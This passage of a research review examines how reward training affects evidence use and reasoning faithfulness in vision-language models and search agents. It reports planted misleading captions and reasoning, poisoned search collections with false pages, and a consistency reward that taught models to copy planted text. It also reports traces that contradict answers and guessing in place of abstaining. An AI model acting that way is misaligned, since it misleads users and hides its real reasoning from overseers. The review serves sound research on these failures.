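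| Model | Built from | Overlap lost, wrong caption | Overlap lost, wrong opening thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | – | 20% | not tested |
| SenseNova-SI | InternVL3-8B | 2% | not tested |

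None of the four reasoning models resisted the caption better than the model it came from, and two did far worse. These models had gone through both outcome-reward training and supervised fine-tuning, the latter on different data and for different purposes, so the table doesn't show which stage did the harm. SenseNova-SI, which its developers fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, is much harder to mislead than its starting model.

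Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their traces agreed with their answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust on every benchmark. Zhao and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from how developers currently train open models, not from the task itself. The comparison is fairer for misleading captions than for wrong opening thoughts, because outsiders can't write into a closed model's reasoning. The researchers instead had to use the prompt to tell these models to begin from the wrong thought, which is probably easier to resist.

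The closed models still make some mistakes even when they read the image correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bunch of four bananas with the caption "This is an image with zero bananas". It counted four, but then reasoned that the caption might be the premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero.

### Accuracy rose while consistency fell

Zhao and colleagues call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning trace. They note that a stricter definition requires an explanation to describe what actually produced the answer. They use a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge this reasoning-answer consistency. On 600 responses from two of the models, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.8% of the time. It was somewhat stricter than the annotators, judging 65% of the responses consistent, compared with their 71%.

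The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves with GRPO to see how consistency develops. A response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. One run used 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, and another added Geometry3K. A third also placed a planted text before 40% of the spatial and counting questions, split equally between correct captions, incorrect captions, correct opening thoughts and incorrect opening thoughts.

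Accuracy rose over training in all three. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally fell, even on questions with no planted text. Training with planted texts brought accuracy under wrong captions close to its normal level, but helped less against wrong opening thoughts. It also didn't stop the decline in consistency. The results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between datasets, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

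Cao and colleagues found independent evidence of the same trend when they judged about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of GRPO training in four vision models. Mismatches between the reasoning trace and the answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's trace and answer disagreed on 8% of questions in CV-Bench, a test of perception, and on 16% in PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had mismatches on 100% of PuzzleVQA questions while getting 51% of the answers right. A trace with no identifiable conclusion counts as a mismatch, so that model may simply have stopped writing usable reasoning.

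In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy with wrong captions and wrong opening thoughts rose during training, so the findings above don't show that the training made models easier to mislead. Some of the inconsistency may be a by-product of using the image. If a model starts from a planted thought that the cat is left of the sofa, sees that it is on the right and answers "right" without revising its reasoning, the judge marks the response as inconsistent. A model that accepts the planted thought and answers "left" gets full marks for consistency. This fits their finding that the existing open models that best withstood wrong opening thoughts were also the least consistent.

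### A consistency reward that taught copying

To make answers consistent with the stated reasoning, Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct answers only if the trace supported them. Consistency then kept pace with accuracy, but the models relied more on misleading text. When the researchers combined this reward with the planted captions and thoughts, training became unstable and often collapsed.

One picture shows carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but its caption wrongly says celery sticks. A model trained on planted texts without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The collapsed model, trained on planted texts with that reward, wrote one sentence repeating the caption and answered "celery sticks".

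The two-route formula shows how a stricter reward can have this effect. In the training questions with a planted text, the text is right half the time. Copying it earns full reward on that half and nothing on the rest, so b is 0.5. Suppose that a model that examines the image is right 70% of the time, and that its trace supports 60% of those correct answers. If only correctness counts, a is 0.7 and training favors examining the image. If consistency counts too, a drops to 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Because a copied answer always agrees with a copied reason, b stays at 0.5, and training now favors copying the text.

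The figures are invented, but Zhao and colleagues offer the same explanation, that right captions became the easiest way to earn the full reward. A model that could reliably tell right captions from wrong ones would do better than either strategy, but they suspect their starting model couldn't.

### Two studies of text models that disagree

Two studies of text-only models appear to contradict each other. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, while *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) finds that the models trained with it are the most faithful.

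*RFEval* is a benchmark of 7,186 questions in mathematics, code, logic, law and other fields, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers record a model's normal response o, then plant the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning and record the new response o′. The pair counts as faithful if

$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

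Here χ is 1 if a response is consistent from start to finish, so that whenever it changes position, it explains what was wrong before. For o′, this requirement also covers the planted argument. κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. Only questions where the planted argument contradicts the model's normal conclusion count.

The definition has a surprising consequence. Say that a model normally works out 17 × 6 as 102, and the planted argument arrives at 112. It could continue in these ways:

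| Reasoning after the planted argument | Final answer | Holds together (χ) | Changed something (κ) | Faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So the result is 112." | 112 | yes | yes | yes |
| "That has a slip: 60 + 42 is 102." | 102 | yes | no | no |
| "The result is 102," without mentioning the slip | 102 | no | no | no |
| "So the result is 112." | 102 | no | yes | no |

Of the four answers, only the wrong one is faithful. Han and colleagues deliberately separate faithfulness from accuracy, but under their formula a model gets no credit even if it finds the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer.

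Across twelve open models, about half the pairs failed, mostly because the response to the planted argument wasn't coherent. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same two models to isolate the effect of training.

| Stage of training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
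| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. It made almost no difference when applied directly to the pretrained MiMo, so rewarding final answers doesn't automatically cause the loss. It is unclear how much explained recoveries contributed to these drops. They were a minority of failures across all twelve models, but a model that got better at catching errors would produce more of these recoveries.

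Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and ask the model to answer using the rest. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence on its own, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer. The original question stays in the prompt in both tests. They call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps.

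| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics | Sufficiency, school mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| Small models, average | 8% | 76% | 55% | 14% |

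They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of genuine reasoning in their sample, but the evidence is weak. They mainly compare models from the same company, such as GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and never test one model before and after this training. The DeepSeek-R1 models they tested are distilled versions, which learned by imitating the original R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of their own. They classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without this training from its behavior in the test, which assumes the conclusion. Nemotron-Ultra, which their table also lists as a model without this training, does about as well in mathematics as o4-mini.

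o4-mini's scores on film reviews look wrong in themselves. The task is to say whether a review is positive or negative. With the whole review in view plus one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini supposedly recovers its original answer 1.6% of the time, when flipping a coin would recover it half the time. Merely shuffling the sentences changed its answer in 91% of cases. It seems unlikely that a capable model reverses its opinion of a film that reliably. A more plausible explanation is that many of these prompts got no readable answer, which the formula would count as a change.

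Low necessity is also hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing a single sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The model needed to reason, but its answer rarely depended on any one sentence, perhaps because later sentences repeat earlier results.

So the two studies measure different things, and both sets of numbers could be right. A model might fail when a step is missing and also override a planted error without saying so. It would then be faithful by Basu and Chakraborty's measure and unfaithful by that of Han and colleagues. *RFEval* is the better evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning itself, because it compares versions of the same model. The truncation experiment by Yu and colleagues also made this kind of comparison, and dependence on the trace fell on about half of the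 tasks.

### Following the reasoning without using the evidence

A model could score perfectly on either test and still make little use of the evidence, because both tests change the trace and leave the evidence unchanged. The celery answer followed from its stated reason but was wrong about the picture. Similarly, a model can invent what a scan shows, reason carefully from the invention and depend on every step. Zafar and colleagues' hallucinated visual reasoning rate comes closer to measuring whether a model uses the evidence, since it involves swapping the image.

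A model that depends closely on its reasoning trace can also be easier to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty showed models their own reasoning with a wrong final answer attached and asked whether they agreed. Models that scored as more dependent on their reasoning steps tended to agree more often, but the correlation of 0.53 came from only eleven models and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

In some cases, a lower faithfulness score might mean better use of evidence. *RFEval* includes 1,093 questions about passages from medical research, and a planted argument can misrepresent the passage. Under the formula, a model is faithful if it accepts the error and answers accordingly, but not if it goes back to the passage and recovers the right answer. On these questions, MiMo's faithfulness score was 69.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement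 learning. The second version may have contradicted itself more, or it may have consulted the passage more. Finding out which would require changing the passage and checking whether the answer changes with it.

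## Search agents: finding documents, weighing them and knowing when to stop

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine before it answers. The models in the previous sections mostly had their evidence in the prompt, but a search agent has to find its own. Its use of evidence therefore includes what it searches for and when it stops searching.

### How Search-R1 learns to search

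Much of the research uses Search-R1, an openly available agent from 2025, or its training recipe. The model is prompted to reason first, send a query if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. A program runs each query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words, and adds the three best matches to the model's context. The model can then answer or search again, usually up to a total of four searches.

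That answer earns 1 if it matches an accepted answer, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this an exact-match reward, and it does not score the search queries. The best-known version of Search-R1 learned from this reward with PPO, which predates GRPO and uses a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

Rewarding only the final answer can still teach a model to look things up. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares average scores on seven sets of factual questions. Answering directly gives 18.1%, adding passages from a single automatic search gives 30.4%, and Search-R1, which is trained this way, gets 43.1%.

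One test question asks when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect went into publishing. An agent has to learn from Flannery's article that he worked for William Randolph Hearst, and from Hearst's article that Hearst went into publishing in 1887. It could fail by answering from memory. It could stop at a page that wrongly gives 1890, or read Hearst's article and still trust the wrong page. And if Hearst's article is missing from the collection, it could guess a year when it should decline to answer. An exact-match reward gives these failures the same score, and it gives full credit to any guess that happens to be right.

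### Deciding whether to search

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with an exact-match reward, then looked for three faults: never searching, repeating a query, and sending a malformed or empty query. About 23% of the smaller model's episodes had at least one fault. In those episodes, the retrieved text contained the right answer 43% of the time and the final answer was right 20% of the time, compared with 64% and 52% in the others. The gap in final-answer accuracy was wider for the larger model, at 17% and 57%.

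Not all of that gap is damage done by bad searching, because a hard question can lead an agent both to repeat itself and to get the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the untrained models made these mistakes, so the reward may have failed to remove the faults without having caused them. (A first stage of training that rewards only retrieving the answer cut the share of faulty episodes to 7%.)

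An agent can also search when it has no need to. In the *Spurious Tool Use* experiments described earlier, Yang and colleagues attached a meaningless tag to factual questions. That tag raised web searches on school mathematics problems by 39 points. A tag reading "[REFERENCE]" raised them by 20 points, and an instruction about the format of the answer raised them by 9.5 points. The untrained model searched on at most 0.4% of mathematics problems, with or without a cue.

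The format instruction also lowered the trained model's accuracy on the school problems, from 93.4% to 81.6%, although the untrained model scored about the same with or without it. Searches on 9.5% of problems can't alone explain a loss of nearly 12 points, so the instruction must have affected something besides the choice of tool.

The researchers think a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well, which here means web search and not Python. In a control experiment consistent with this view, adding the search cues to mathematics problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. But the control changed the cue's meaning as well as the tool, so the evidence that competence matters comes mainly from comparing two tools that also differ in other ways.

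To remove the habit, they had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted a penalty for every call that wasn't:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

A correct answer after one needless search earns 0.5, and after two it earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer given without tools. The judge sees the question, the tool and the query, but must ignore whether the query looks reasonable. With this reward, searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy held up. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where the agent should never search, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it.

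### Eight copies of a false claim

On the web, a false claim may appear on many pages while the source that would settle the matter appears only once. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested what search agents do in that situation. They took 1,114 multi-step questions, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. Then they had a language model write short pages asserting a plausible wrong answer and added one, three or eight of them to the collection, leaving the original passage in place.

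One false page made agents switch to the planted answer on between 29% and 48% of the questions they had previously got right, and eight false pages did so on between 58% and 73%, across five untrained models and seven released agents. Size didn't help, as Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter version switched on 63% of these questions and its 7-billion-parameter version on 61%.

The agents tended to follow the eight added pages whether these were true or false. Accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57% when the pages gave the true answer, and fell to 5–9% when they gave the false one. Search-R1 ran about 2.5 searches per question on the clean collection and 1.9 with the eight pages added, in both cases. It tended to stop as soon as a passage offered an answer.

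Accepting the first stated answer is a sensible habit on ordinary Wikipedia, where the first passage that states an answer is usually right. In the two-route formula, this habit succeeds often enough during training that further checking adds little reward. The training collection never contained many false pages, so the reward didn't favor the extra search.

### Did the reward make agents easier to mislead?

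Yang, Zeng and Li report that Search-R1 gave in to the false claim more often than the 7-billion-parameter model it was trained from, by four to five points at every number of copies. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the problem. This difference is weak evidence by itself. The shares cover only questions that each agent first got right, perhaps 200 for the untrained model and 300 for Search-R1, so the margin of error is roughly nine points. The prompts also differed, because the untrained model's prompt allowed it to abstain instead of repeating the false claim.

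Their own training runs are more useful, because these compare each model with a version trained on exact match under the same prompt. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after that training.

| Model | Overturned by one copy | Overturned by eight copies | Found the source, eight copies | Correct, eight copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 5.1% → 11.6% | 2.8% → 5.3% |
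| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 7.1% → 15.9% | 5.5% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 10.8% → 17.6% | 3.8% → 9.8% |

After training, the two Qwen models became easier to overturn with eight copies, but Llama did not. With a single copy, two of the three models became harder to overturn. All three found the original source more often after training and gave more correct answers amid the false pages. The share overturned can rise even as correct answers increase, because the trained models get more questions right to begin with.

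The reward evidently taught the agents to search more. In a test with a different search engine, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.2 searches per clean question before exact-match training and 2.5 afterwards. With eight false pages, the average rose from 1.1 to 2.0. Stopping after two searches may still be too early.

To find where the answers were lost, Yang, Zeng and Li separated the episodes in which the 7-billion-parameter model retrieved the original source from those in which it did not. The figures again cover only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean collection.

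| False copies | Source found | Overturned, source found | Overturned, source missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 52.6% → 72.0% | 39.2% → 27.0% | 52.2% → 56.8% |
| Three | 26.3% → 42.7% | 31.4% → 42.5% | 67.1% → 72.2% |
| Eight | 20.1% → 31.2% | 30.8% → 33.7% | 69.7% → 81.9% |

Once an agent has the source, eight false pages mislead it about as often as one does. But even with the right passage in front of it, an agent still adopted the false answer about a third of the time, so the researchers are too generous when they infer that agents weigh evidence well and that the failure lies in finding it. The figure for the untrained model with eight false pages also rests on only about 40 questions, but the difference between finding and missing the source is too large to be due to chance.

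The last column shows that exact-match training did harm the agent's performance when it missed the source. Eight copies overturned 82% of its answers in these episodes, up from 70% before training. The agent had found several pages that agreed with one another and none that disagreed, so it had some reason to believe them. The untrained model sometimes declined to answer in this position, but the trained one almost never did.

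Requiring more searches helps a little. When Yang, Zeng and Li blocked Search-R1 from answering until it had made three searches, the share of episodes that found the source rose from 14% to 29.5%, and the share overturned by eight copies fell from 64% to 55.5%. Most of the damage remains because about 70% of episodes still never reach the source, partly because agents spend their extra searches on the false answer. In one example, Search-R1 looked up the wrongly named songwriter, confirmed that he wrote songs for the right singer, and stopped. Yang, Zeng and Li instead treat the remaining 55.5% as a sign that agents defer to the majority even after finding the source. But if finding the source lowers the risk by about 48 points, as in the last row of the table, finding it in another 15.5% of episodes should lower the total by about 7.5 points, slightly less than the actual fall of 9 points.

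### Answering while several answers remain possible

It is hard to say when an agent searching documents has seen enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that stop gathering evidence too early, using games where a computer can work out exactly when the evidence is sufficient. The agents are vision-language models that solve visual puzzles or do tasks in simulated kitchens. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups before naming one. After it has lifted two wrong cups, each of the other two has a 50% chance of hiding the cylinder. The paper counts the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer reaches a probability of 95% or, in the kitchens, when the agent has seen everything the task requires.

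The prompt told the models to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, but 76% to 87% of the untrained models' answers came too early. The table shows how all episodes ended for two of the three models before training, after GRPO with an outcome reward, and after the researchers' own method.

| Model and training | Right, enough evidence | Right, too early | Wrong, too early | Wrong, enough evidence | No answer |
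| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 17.8% | 9.9% | 59.1% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, outcome reward | 21.6% | 9.9% | 62.1% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, new method | 40.2% | 8.3% | 31.0% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 11.8% | 11.7% | 72.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, outcome reward | 11.2% | 11.6% | 73.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, new method | 34.2% | 8.1% | 33.9% | 14.6% | 9.2% |

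The outcome reward barely changed how often these agents answered early. Its main effect on Qwen3.5-4B was that the agent nearly always finished with some answer. The reward gives so little guidance because early guesses can earn it too. In the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, they made up half of the correct answers and so half of the reward it could earn. By the end of training, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups also contained no successful episode, so the model learned nothing from them.

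Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. But GRPO raised every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 6.0 points on new games of the kind it had practised, and most of the losses came on the other two benchmarks, which the models had not practised. A single 27-point drop accounts for more than half of PPO's average loss. The outcome reward therefore failed to teach agents patience, but there is little evidence that it makes them less patient in general.

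Sin and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one that uses the exact probabilities. With two cups left, lifting another costs nothing and naming a cup scores about −7.4, even if the guess would have been right. This raised accuracy by 17.1 points on average. They then split the gain by how much evidence e the agent held when it answered. If f(e) is the share of episodes in which the agent answers at that level and a(e) is the accuracy of those answers, the gain over the base model is

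$$\sum_e \big(f_{\text{new}}(e)-f_{\text{base}}(e)\big)\,\bar a(e) \;+\; \sum_e \big(a_{\text{new}}(e)-a_{\text{base}}(e)\big)\,\bar f(e)$$

where a bar marks the average of the two agents. Suppose a base model has enough evidence in 20% of its episodes and a trained one in 60%. With enough evidence they are right 80% and 75% of the time, and otherwise both are right 10% of the time. Accuracy rises from 24% to 49%. Having more evidence contributes 0.4 × 77.5 − 0.4 × 10, or 27 points, and answering slightly worse from the same evidence takes away 0.4 × 5, or 2 points.

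The measured split follows the same pattern. Gathering more evidence contributed 26.7, 15.8 and 31.8 points on the three benchmarks, while changes in accuracy at the same level of evidence contributed −8.5, −2.8 and +0.3. The trained agents read more evidence before answering but had not become better at interpreting it. This agrees with the *EchoSpec* finding that obtaining the evidence matters more than weighing it.

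The agents had often answered even when their own output showed that the search was unfinished. Some versions listed the answers they still considered possible before every action. When the evidence was insufficient and this list named several answers, the untrained models still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training with the new reward, they did so on at most 2.2% of such turns. Adding a reward for the accuracy of the list itself did not raise accuracy further. With this added reward, one model answered almost every time its list had a single entry, in 98% of cases where the evidence supported that entry and 95% where it did not.

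The method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and how likely each one is, which nobody can compute for a web search.

### Long searches that still fail

Some research suggests that early stopping is not the main problem. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six larger open models up to 128 turns on each of 830 difficult questions. The questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, where people have marked the documents that contain each answer.

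On each of 366 questions, some agents retrieved a marked document and others didn't. Those that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others were right 2.2% of the time, so these agents almost never answered correctly from what they already knew.

The questions partly explain this encouraging result about evidence use. They are almost impossible to answer from memory, so any reward for correct answers favors searching. The same agents might not search as faithfully for a question whose usual answer is nearly always right. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare the models with earlier versions of themselves, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

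Unsuccessful runs in this study were about two to three times as long as successful ones. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent at 74.1%, typically ran 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, typically ran 33 and scored 38.0%. An agent that has found nothing keeps looking, so the length is probably more a result of failure than a cause. The contrast with Search-R1 makes sense if agents stop searching when they find an answer on a page. They could find one immediately in the false copies, which is rarely possible with the documents in BrowseComp-Plus.

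For five of the six agents, more than half of the errors came in runs that never retrieved a document containing the answer. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with 52% of its errors in runs that had retrieved one. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions when given the relevant documents directly, so most of the documents are usable once an agent has them.

### Having the document and not using it

An agent may retrieve a document without opening it or accepting its content. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested these steps separately on the same benchmark. For each of four open models, they collected questions that the model got wrong from memory (conflict items, in the sense used earlier). They then supplied passages containing the right answer and, in some conditions, began the conversation with the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently.

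That one sentence lowered the accuracy of the model Nemotron by 16.1 points, though the passages were the same. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. The two models failed differently. When gpt-oss no longer gave the correct answer after the user insisted, it more often declined to answer than repeated the user's error.

In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, the researchers let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search, and placed the document containing the answer at the top of their first search results. The agents saw its title and a short preview but often didn't open it. Putting the deciding passage directly into the context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Even then, in 19 of 51 episodes, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out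 of turns and gave no answer. Showing agents 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of key documents they retrieved by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents' reasoning after each set of retrieved passages was grounded in those passages. Search-R1's reasoning passed in 69% of cases on Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, and in 56% on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps. A variant of Search-R1 whose training included a reward for format was just as accurate, at 48.8% against 48.0% on Natural Questions, but its reasoning passed only 24% of the time.

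The variant usually received the passages and wrote its next query without a word about what it had read. On Natural Questions, its last piece of reasoning contained the final answer in only 3% of episodes. Yet its accuracy was far above what the model achieves without searching, so it must have been using the passages, just not in writing. This resembles the vision models whose traces and answers parted. It is a loss for anyone who wants to check the agent's work, and the equal accuracy gives no hint of it. The comparison has no untrained model, so it can't show whether the exact-match reward itself lowered Search-R1's score. (Adding a small reward for grounded reasoning raised both the grounding and the accuracy of Search-R1.)

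### Why exact match teaches guessing

Sometimes no document settles the question, and the right response is to abstain. Whether an agent learns this depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. An agent whose best answer is right with probability p can expect

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

from answering. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, if

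$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 1, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with L = 3, if it is more than 75% sure. Exact match sets L to zero, so the threshold is also zero, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest refusal.

Yang, Zeng and Li found that models abstained less often on questions they lacked the evidence to answer after training with the Search-R1 recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that allowed it to abstain and tested it on questions whose source they had deleted from the collection. It abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but within 100 training steps the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs. With the same training, the rate fell from 36% to 5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 5% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

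The fall in abstention from 47% to 3% doesn't show clearly how much was lost, because the models were already poor at telling when to abstain. They abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the source was missing than when it was present. Most of the original 47% was therefore general reluctance to answer, and only a small part was a response to missing evidence. Training reduced both, and with abstention at 3%, the difference between the two conditions can be at most 3 points.

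The habit of abstaining may also not be entirely gone. The released Search-R1 abstains on 0.2% of the deleted-source questions with its usual prompt, but on 36.6% with a prompt that offers abstention as an option. It also abstains on 30.2% when the source is present, so whether it abstains still hardly depends on whether the source is there. Training probably gave the model little occasion to unlearn abstaining, because its usual prompt doesn't offer that option.

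A penalty isn't the only way to make abstaining worthwhile. If a share u of the training questions has no answer and abstaining on those earns 1, then abstaining earns u on average, and answering is better only if

$$p > \frac{L+u}{1+L}$$

Even with L = 0, the threshold is now u instead of zero. The measurements are consistent with this. When Yang, Zeng and Li included deleted-source questions in the training, the model abstained on 31.3% of such questions even with no penalty. Penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 raised the rate to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on the clean collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9% over the same range because the model answered less often.

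GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, L, can cancel out. Suppose two of five responses to a question abstain and three are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, −L, −L and −L. Their mean is −0.6L and their standard deviation is about 0.49L, so each abstention gets an advantage of 0.6L/0.49L, or +1.22, and each wrong answer gets −0.82. A penalty of 0.01 therefore pushes the model towards abstaining as hard as a penalty of 100. With L = 0.1, training with this version of GRPO led the agents to abstain on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages in proportion to L.

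### Training on altered collections

Yang, Zeng and Li combined these ideas in a training method, also called EchoSpec. They alter the document collection in ways that have a known effect on the right answer. For the question about Hearst, the alterations would be:

| Change to the collection | Right response |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1887 |
| Add paraphrases of the source | 1887 |
| Add pages that claim 1890 | 1887 |
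| Add pages that claim 1887 without support | 1887 |
| Edit the source to say 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete the source | Abstain |

The pages with true claims and those with false claims have the same wording except for the answer, so an agent can't tell them apart by their style or number and has to find the source.

Untrained agents rarely search past the false pages, so reinforcement learning alone would have few successes to reinforce. The first stage therefore supplies demonstrations from a 32-billion-parameter model, which searches for articles using a note that names the ones it needs. The researchers keep only episodes in which the model never mentions the note and every article title it uses has already appeared in the question or an earlier result. They then remove the note and train the agent to imitate the remaining 3,582 episodes.

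The second stage is GRPO without the division. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the source and 0.25 if it didn't. A wrong answer loses 0.1, and abstaining earns 1 if the source is gone and 0 otherwise. The agent also gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it. This bonus depends only on what the agent retrieved, so it doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining. With L = 0.1, the confidence threshold for answering is about 9% if the agent has the source and 0.1/0.35, or about 29%, if it doesn't. The reward therefore still favors guessing at fairly low confidence.

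The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns are averages over seven ordinary question sets with no false pages.

| Training | Overturned by eight copies | Found the source, eight copies | Abstains, source deleted | Right when it answers | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 28.8% |
| Exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
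| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% | 47.1% | 34.9% |

After this training, false copies overturn far fewer of the agent's answers, and the improvement carried over to two search engines it had not trained with. On ordinary questions, the agent gets slightly fewer right than after exact-match training, but it is wrong less often when it does answer. It would probably have missed most of the questions it declines, since Search-R1 gets 78% of them wrong.

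Both stages contributed. Demonstrations alone reduced the share overturned to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning alone left it at 69.4%. Removing the retrieval bonus, or giving full reward to answers without the source, made no clear difference to how the agent handled eight false copies. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the demonstrations instead of the larger one, the share overturned was 51.5%, so a large part of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

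The agent still performs poorly in absolute terms. With eight false pages, it finds the source in about a quarter of episodes and answers 16.7% of the questions correctly. It abstains on 37.6% of questions when the source is missing and 27.8% when it is present, so it distinguishes the two cases little better than before. Some of its resistance to false pages also seems to depend on familiar wording. Eight false pages overturned 19.0% of its answers when they were written by the language model that wrote the training pages, and 38.8% when they were written by another model.

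Of these tests, editing the source comes closest to a counterfactual pair, because it changes the right answer but keeps the question the same. The untrained model gave the new answer on 7.9% and 10.2% of questions in the two test sets. The EchoSpec agent gave it on 13.5% and 16.9%. Search-R1, trained on exact match alone, gave it on 15.0% and 19.3%, so the plain outcome reward nearly doubled how often the model followed the document. The researchers suggest that the EchoSpec agent sometimes abstains when an edited passage contradicts what it remembers. They don't report how often any agent answered both versions correctly.

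## Correct answers from flawed reasoning, and feedback on the steps

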